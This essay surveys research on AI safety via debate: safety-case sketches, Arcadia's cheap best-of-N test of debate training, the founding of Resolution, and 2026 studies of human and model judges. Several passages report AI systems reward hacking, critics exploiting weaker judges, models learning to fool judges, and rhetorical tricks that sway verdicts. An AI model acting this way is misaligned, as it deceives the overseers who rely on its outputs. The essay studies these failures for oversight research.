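Little of this evidence exists. DeepMind's training study gives some evidence on whether debate rewards good answers, but only in competition mathematics. In the NYU experiments, even practised human judges were sometimes confidently wrong. According to Resolution, the nonprofit Irving co-founded in 2026, guarantees that training will converge on safe behaviour exist for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks.

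The paper concludes that its argument "is not strong with current techniques" and describes the sketch as most useful for identifying research problems. The sketch became the basis for the alignment section of the institute's research agenda.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally. In industries with a long history of safety cases, engineers use them from the design stage onward to find and reduce hazards. The paper argues that alignment researchers too often use them to justify a finished system. This criticism seems only partly fair to the debate sketch, which begins with how to train the system and continues after release. But a case limited to one training method can easily leave out hazards unrelated to training.

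### A cheaper test of debate training

Companies will need to know which rules for a debate hold up once models train hard to win. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* describes a way to test this before paying for a training run. Arcadia is a separate research group from the institute. Its method imitates training by generating many attempts and keeping the ones that score best:

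1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution. In longer debates it also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, reads each exchange and gives the probability that the solution is right.
3. The researchers work out how each solution would score against the most damaging of *m* critiques.
4. They keep the best-scoring of *n* solutions and check whether it is correct. Raising *n* or *m* imitates more training for that side.

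With rebuttals, this takes over 52,000 calls to Sonnet and costs about $500 per problem. The main experiments used 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, chosen because Sonnet got them right at most 60% of the time.

Without a critic, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, the chosen solutions won more often but were correct less often, the same reward hacking that DeepMind saw in RLAIF. Adding a critic reversed this on the programming problems and also helped with the formal proofs. A rebuttal helped further with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs, where giving Sonnet more time to think worked better than debate.

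Choosing stronger critiques made no significant difference overall in one study, probably the one by Gould and colleagues that DeepMind's researchers contrasted with their own. A follow-up analysis by Arcadia Alignment suggests this is because much of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over many critiques, and less from making the critic more adversarial.

One of the programming problems shows how a critique can win for a partly bad reason. The program has to calculate the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a branching network. Sonnet's solution used a formula that fits the one worked example in the problem. A weak critique tested the formula on a centre with two neighbours, calculating 6 steps and finding that the formula also gives 6. The judge still put the chance that the solution was right at 59%. A stronger critique calculated 4 steps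 for the same network, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The critic was right that the formula is wrong and picked a good test, but got the arithmetic wrong. The walk reaches one neighbour on the first step. After that, each attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so the average is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 steps. The critique convinced the judge despite the error.

The study can't rule out that better critics help. The estimates became noisier as the researchers selected critics more strongly, and the study used only 28 problems. To save money, the researchers also switched off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics sometimes listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. Selecting among existing attempts also can't reveal tricks that a model would learn over a whole training run and then use on every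 problem.

### From the institute to Resolution

Besides its own research, the institute's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the team's strategy was a bet on building up the field.

He left the institute in 2026 for family reasons. His partner was better off back in the United States, and he thought he could do his work only in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts left the alignment team to help found Resolution, and other members of the team joined them. The institute lost several people who had worked on debate, but this time many of them stayed together.

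Resolution, originally called Sequent, brings these researchers together with Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. Resolution has a base in Berkeley and plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Research directors will run their own areas and report to Irving.

Resolution began with one funder, the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving, which granted it $160 million. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base grant that includes a small budget for supporting research elsewhere. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The money will pay for small and medium-sized experiments but "no large training runs".

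Debate is only one part of Resolution's plan. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the first research areas were learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas (the patterns of character that models pick up in training), agent foundations and philosophy. Scalable oversight includes debate, amplification and other methods. Resolution expects any of its bets could fail and hopes a few will succeed.

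The combination with Timaeus makes particular sense for debate because the prover-estimator debate theorem describes what happens at an equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches it. In its launch announcement, Resolution calls a method like debate "useless" if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria, and hopes learning theory can predict which equilibria training will reach.

Resolution also wants AI systems to do much of the research. It thinks theory suits them because a program can check a formal proof, while promising experimental results may be misleading. Irving's team admits that models still lack the judgment to choose good definitions or decide which theorems matter, and that mistakes in these choices are hard to catch. Supervising the automated researchers is therefore itself a scalable oversight problem.

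The founders considered joining an AI company instead, which would have given them easier access to frontier models. They stayed independent partly because they may find only obstacles, and they could warn about those more loudly from outside. They also think that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to a few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Irving won't have the large models that Anthropic considered necessary for work on debate. He plans to show, in theory or in small experiments, that one training algorithm works where another fails, and then persuade a company to test the successful one at full scale.

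## Whether the departures explain debate's absence from production training

Several debate researchers kept working at companies that train frontier models, so the departures from OpenAI don't easily explain debate's absence from production training. Amodei and Askell went to Anthropic, Irving spent years at DeepMind, and Saunders and Ouyang stayed at OpenAI for a while. Christiano and Barnes did leave OpenAI for organizations that train no frontier models, and Irving joined one when he left DeepMind in 2024.

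| Place | People who worked on debate | Frontier models | Means to train them | Commercial reason to use debate | Published debate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to 2020 | Irving, Christiano, Amodei, Barnes | Yes, but poor at dialogue | Yes | Slight, since people could judge most answers | Theory, digit experiment, human debates |
| OpenAI from 2021 | Saunders, Ouyang | Yes | Yes | Better ratings for ChatGPT, which critics could also supply | A small imitation of two-step debate |
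| Google DeepMind | Irving, Brown-Cohen, Kenton | Yes | Yes | Less reward hacking when a model is the judge | Tests without training (2024), training (2026) |
| Anthropic | Amodei, Askell, Bowman | Yes | Yes | Slight, since Constitutional AI met the immediate need | Training on a reading task (2023) |
| ARC | Christiano | No | No | None | An argument that debate might not be enough |
| METR | Barnes | Access for testing | No | None | None known |
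| UK AISI, then Resolution | Irving, Pfau | Access for testing at the institute | No | None | Theorems, safety case sketch |

All three companies had frontier models, the means to train them, and people who knew debate, so the departures didn't leave debate without a company able to pursue it. Yet none of the companies' papers on debate or critiques describes a released model that learned by debating. If the departures held debate back, they did so by separating people whose work depended on each other.

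### The case that dispersal did the damage

In 2019 one team at OpenAI worked on debate's theory and ran debates between people, while the company was already training large language models. Later, DeepMind and UK AISI did most of the theory, NYU ran the human debates, and Anthropic and DeepMind did the training. Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in December 2020, and DeepMind published the first large training study five years and eight months later, in August 2026.

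The separation may also have slowed the spread of ideas. In an interview recorded on 29 June 2026, Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hadn't fully understood obfuscated arguments "until a couple of years ago" (Reed, 2026). He probably meant around 2024, more than three years after his former colleagues described the problem in print. He had helped with the first human debates but left OpenAI before they wrote up the problem.

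He then helped design prover-estimator debate to deal with the problem, at an institute that couldn't train a frontier model with it. DeepMind's researchers could, but in 2026 they trained with a simpler form of debate, made up of a solution, a critique and sometimes a rebuttal. If the method's designers had been on the same team as people who could train frontier models, that team might have tried prover-estimator debate sooner.

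Irving also says that AI companies do hardly any theory because decades of machine learning have taught them that experiments work. He exaggerates a little, since two DeepMind researchers co-wrote his 2026 theorem on how little a judge has to read. But if he is broadly right, a company that lost a debate theorist had little reason to look for another.

His advice to safety researchers suggests the opposite. He wants many of them to leave AI companies for governments, and he thinks they overrate how much their own agenda depends on them. He said the company would probably "pick up the slack" to some degree if they left. DeepMind did so, publishing its training study more than two years after he left.

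OpenAI was in a worse position to do this. Its human debates had only two main researchers left, and by April 2021 neither was still working on them there. Losing two people could easily end a project that small.

### What was already in the way

The earliest obstacle was that the models weren't capable enough. Irving recalls that when he arrived at OpenAI in the summer of 2017, Christiano and the researcher Alec Radford had tried RLHF on language without success. Debate requires much more of a model than RLHF does. Even in the autumn of 2023, Anthropic's team had Claude 2 write single essays because earlier models couldn't keep up an exchange.

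That autumn falls almost exactly halfway between the December 2020 write-up and DeepMind's study. If OpenAI's team had stayed together, it would probably have spent the first half waiting for better models, as everyone else did. The departures could explain some of the delay in the second half.

Ideas can also take years to work well even when nobody abandons them. In 2018 Irving thought that internet text contains good and bad ways of reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones. He promised Amodei a document called "Language is enough to get to AGI" and wrote it in early 2019. OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in better reasoning, but o1, the model that made this kind of training work well, came out about five years later, in 2024. Irving had expected it sooner. He guesses that the training algorithms needed tuning and that the underlying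 models first had to get good enough at correcting their own errors.

The problem of obfuscated arguments also predates most of the departures, though not Irving's. It is different because better models don't remove it and may even be better at constructing such arguments. If the team had stayed together, it might have found a remedy sooner, but it might also have spent more years stuck on the problem, since Irving still says there is no good solution.

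### What the companies with models did

Who worked at a company does seem to have affected which experiments it ran. Anthropic and DeepMind, where debate's authors went, both trained models to debate. OpenAI, which had lost all three authors, published a crude imitation of debate in an appendix and went on to build CriticGPT. The dispersal explanation predicts this pattern in research. It also predicts that Anthropic or DeepMind would have gone further than OpenAI in using debate for products, but there is no public sign that either did.

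Amodei blamed the weakness of the models for debate's absence from production training, and Barnes had never much expected anyone to train with debate itself. Irving's interviewer in 2026 didn't ask him why companies hadn't adopted debate, but some of his other answers are relevant.

Irving expects companies to try many ways of having models supervise models and to keep whichever work on their current models. If a method makes a model weak, staff notice that the model isn't useful and change the method. They may not notice if a method makes a very capable model misaligned. Companies that choose this way will favour methods that help now, while debate's main benefit is supposed to come once models are more capable than their supervisors.

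Irving comes closest to blaming the departures when he suspects that AI companies end up with the people who trust generalization most. On that view, the departures changed what the companies thought they needed. But he and Amodei already disagreed about how far to trust generalization while both were at OpenAI, so the departures can at most have widened that disagreement.

### RLHF lost some of the same people

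RLHF is a useful comparison because it shares two authors with debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) credits RLHF to a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Amodei. Christiano, Amodei and Brown all left OpenAI around the start of 2021, but by 2022 RLHF was OpenAI's main technique for aligning the models it sold. Ouyang and Wu, who had stayed, are the first two authors of that year's paper on using RLHF to train language models to follow instructions. Anthropic, where Amodei and Brown went, also trained its first assistants with RLHF.

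RLHF had several advantages that had nothing to do with staff:

- A person only has to compare two answers. In debate, someone has to follow an argument.
- Only one model has to improve. Debate needs two players of similar strength, and its training fails if either finds an easy way to win.
- The model doesn't have to argue well before training can start.
- Customers notice quickly when a model follows instructions better. They are much less likely to notice that it has stopped exploiting a judge's mistakes on questions they can't check.

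The comparison with RLHF has weaknesses. OpenAI lost Christiano but gained Leike, who had also co-written the 2017 paper, while nobody of similar standing arrived to take over debate. RLHF was also further along and had more people working on it, including Ouyang and Wu. The two methods aren't really alternatives, since the 2018 debate proposal included training a model on human verdicts, much as RLHF does. RLHF would probably have reached products first even if everyone had stayed.

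So a company can lose a method's originators and still adopt the method if it badly wants the result. The RLHF case is much weaker evidence about a method with distant benefits and few supporters, which may depend far more on a determined advocate.

### Debate before a weaker model

Another explanation is that debate didn't work well enough. Three 2026 studies, all from outside the organizations in the table, tested how much debate helps a judge.

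Elasky and colleagues had one model, the proposer, solve a programming problem or visual puzzle and argue for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer argued alone. No model had to defend an answer it had judged wrong. DeepMind's 2024 study had also used open consultancy, which is a fairer baseline than assigning the consultant an answer.

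The score combines the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions. For right solutions it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts right solutions that the judge accepts, FP wrong ones it accepts and FN right ones it rejects. The researchers calculated the same figure for spotting wrong solutions and averaged the two, which gives the "macro-F1". A judge that accepts everything gets zero on the second half, however many of the solutions are right.

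| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant. Running two proposers instead of one didn't close the gap on the programming problems, so extra computing power alone didn't explain the benefit there.

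Elasky and colleagues found that success went together with two conditions: the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The judge's own skill at the task doesn't explain which judges gained. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles and gained a lot, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and made no measurable gain.

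When the gpt-oss judge heard only from the proposer, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the cases it judged correctly, depending on the format. With a critic present, this fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge mostly summarized what each side had said. The judges that benefited from debate kept working through the problems themselves.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions failed in the same two cases, so nobody can tell which mattered more. The study still suggests that debate's usefulness depends on details of a model's behaviour that no one could have tested in 2020. Even the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in 2025, didn't meet the conditions.

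### Human judges and their weaknesses

People did better than most models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One subject was supersonic aircraft, and someone who believes such aircraft never existed will probably also get a question about 1970s aviation policy wrong.

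The researchers recruited people so that about half started with the wrong general belief. Each participant chose between two claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Including the group experiments, 507 people took part. The table shows how often judges were right before and after the debate. The models here had no prior belief written into their prompts.

| Judge | Before | After |
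|---|---|---|
| People, after hearing one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's gains after a debate were significant, as were GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss, but Claude Sonnet 4's fall was not. Debate gave model judges no comparable benefit in most of the other settings, though Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% when its instructions included a prior belief about the subject. That belief was right in half the cases and wrong in the rest.

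The human result is encouraging but modest. With two options, judges who ignored their beliefs and guessed at random would have improved from 41.3% to about 50%, which is over half of the actual improvement. The percentages fit 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after. Random guessing would produce 53 or more correct answers about 9% of the time, so it isn't certain that the judges ended up better than chance. Their accuracy was far below the 90% that OpenAI's team had wanted.

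Debate helped human judges more reliably than model judges, which is awkward for a company because human verdicts are too expensive for most of a training run, so the judge would usually be a model. However, several of the models tested could already answer most of the questions, so they had little room to improve.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric could sway human judges. They wrote debates about who was guilty in four detective stories and had one side use one of four rhetorical tricks: jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or heavy reliance on a first impression. Across 369 participants, the side using the trick gained 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was right or wrong. None of the four tricks had a significant effect by itself.

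The paper's title overstates the result. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had shifted at least one of six model judges towards the side using the trick and none away from it, so they selected debates that were likely to have an effect. Only one debater used the trick in each debate, whereas both would learn it in self-play. The advantage might then cancel out, or the debaters might exchange capital letters and accusations, as DeepMind's did.

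Participants were also right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories may explain the difference. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This finding is more useful for designing debates, because telling judges what to look for might help. But the participants who focused on the evidence may simply have been more careful readers.

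None of the three studies trained a model. Their results probably understate debate's value, because Kenton and colleagues found that its main benefit appeared during training, when the model without an opponent learned to fool the judge. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these results that debate was ready for products in 2021 but went unused.

The "not ready" explanation partly overlaps with the dispersal explanation, however. Irving and Askell called for research on human judges in 2019, and seven years later Liu and colleagues presented their study as a response. DeepMind's researchers needed trial and error to find rules that stopped the critic from cheating. A larger team that had stayed together could have started both kinds of work earlier, though nobody can say how much earlier. Some of debate's immaturity must come from how few people worked on it.

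### Cheaper rewards

Debate also had to compete with easier methods. DeepMind found that debate trains more slowly than RLAIF and encourages the critic to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. A company would accept these drawbacks only for a benefit that easier methods couldn't provide.

A single critique may provide much of that benefit. When Elasky and colleagues showed the judge only the solution and the critic's first response, the scores of the three successful pairings barely changed, and the judge gave the same verdict as with the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Someone who needs one reliable verdict could therefore skip the rest of the debate. This makes OpenAI's turn towards critics look more reasonable, though its researchers made that choice years before this evidence existed.

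Elasky and colleagues didn't test rebuttals in training, where they may still matter. In DeepMind's experiments, a reply from the first debater made up for much of a weak judge's poor performance. Debate without rebuttals may be enough while judges are fairly good but inadequate later, when the original proposal was supposed to become necessary.

Developers adopted other methods for the remaining tasks where debate might have been used. Debate is unnecessary when a program can check the answer. Kenton and colleagues say that if correct answers were available, "one would simply use them directly". According to Elasky and colleagues, training with such checks has brought models level with the best people on some tasks. For tasks like creative writing or designing experiments, they say that developers rely substantially on expert labels, ratings by a model, or both.

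Irving thinks the companies can extend this a long way by spending heavily on data for tasks that are each slightly harder to check than the last. As long as that works, debate is needed only for tasks that have no answer key and on which an AI judge is too easy to fool. There will be more of those tasks as models improve, but a company can tolerate some reward hacking, or stop training early, before it resorts to a second debater.

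Displacement by other methods best explains debate's absence after 2022, when RLAIF and later verifiable rewards became available. It can't explain why debate went unused before then, but the weakness of the models can. Together, these two explanations account for the whole period without the departures, which is the main reason to doubt that the departures were decisive. The departures may still have had some effect, because a well-staffed debate team might have noticed sooner that RLAIF needed an opponent.

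### How much outsiders can know

All of this assumes that no company trains its production models with debate, which outsiders can't verify. Even Irving, who used to train such models, told 80,000 Hours only that he believed companies have models judge the results of training tasks.

Published research doesn't settle whether debate is used in production training either. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary problem set and training algorithm, so outsiders can't fully repeat the experiment even though DeepMind described it. If DeepMind did use debate to train a released Gemini model, it would have no obligation to announce it.

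A company could also adopt debate without calling it that. If it already has a model judge its answers, it could show the judge a critique from a second model and reward the second model whenever the answer loses. That would be DeepMind's two-turn debate, even if the company called it a critic or an improved grader. Users couldn't tell from the finished model, because it would answer their questions without debating.
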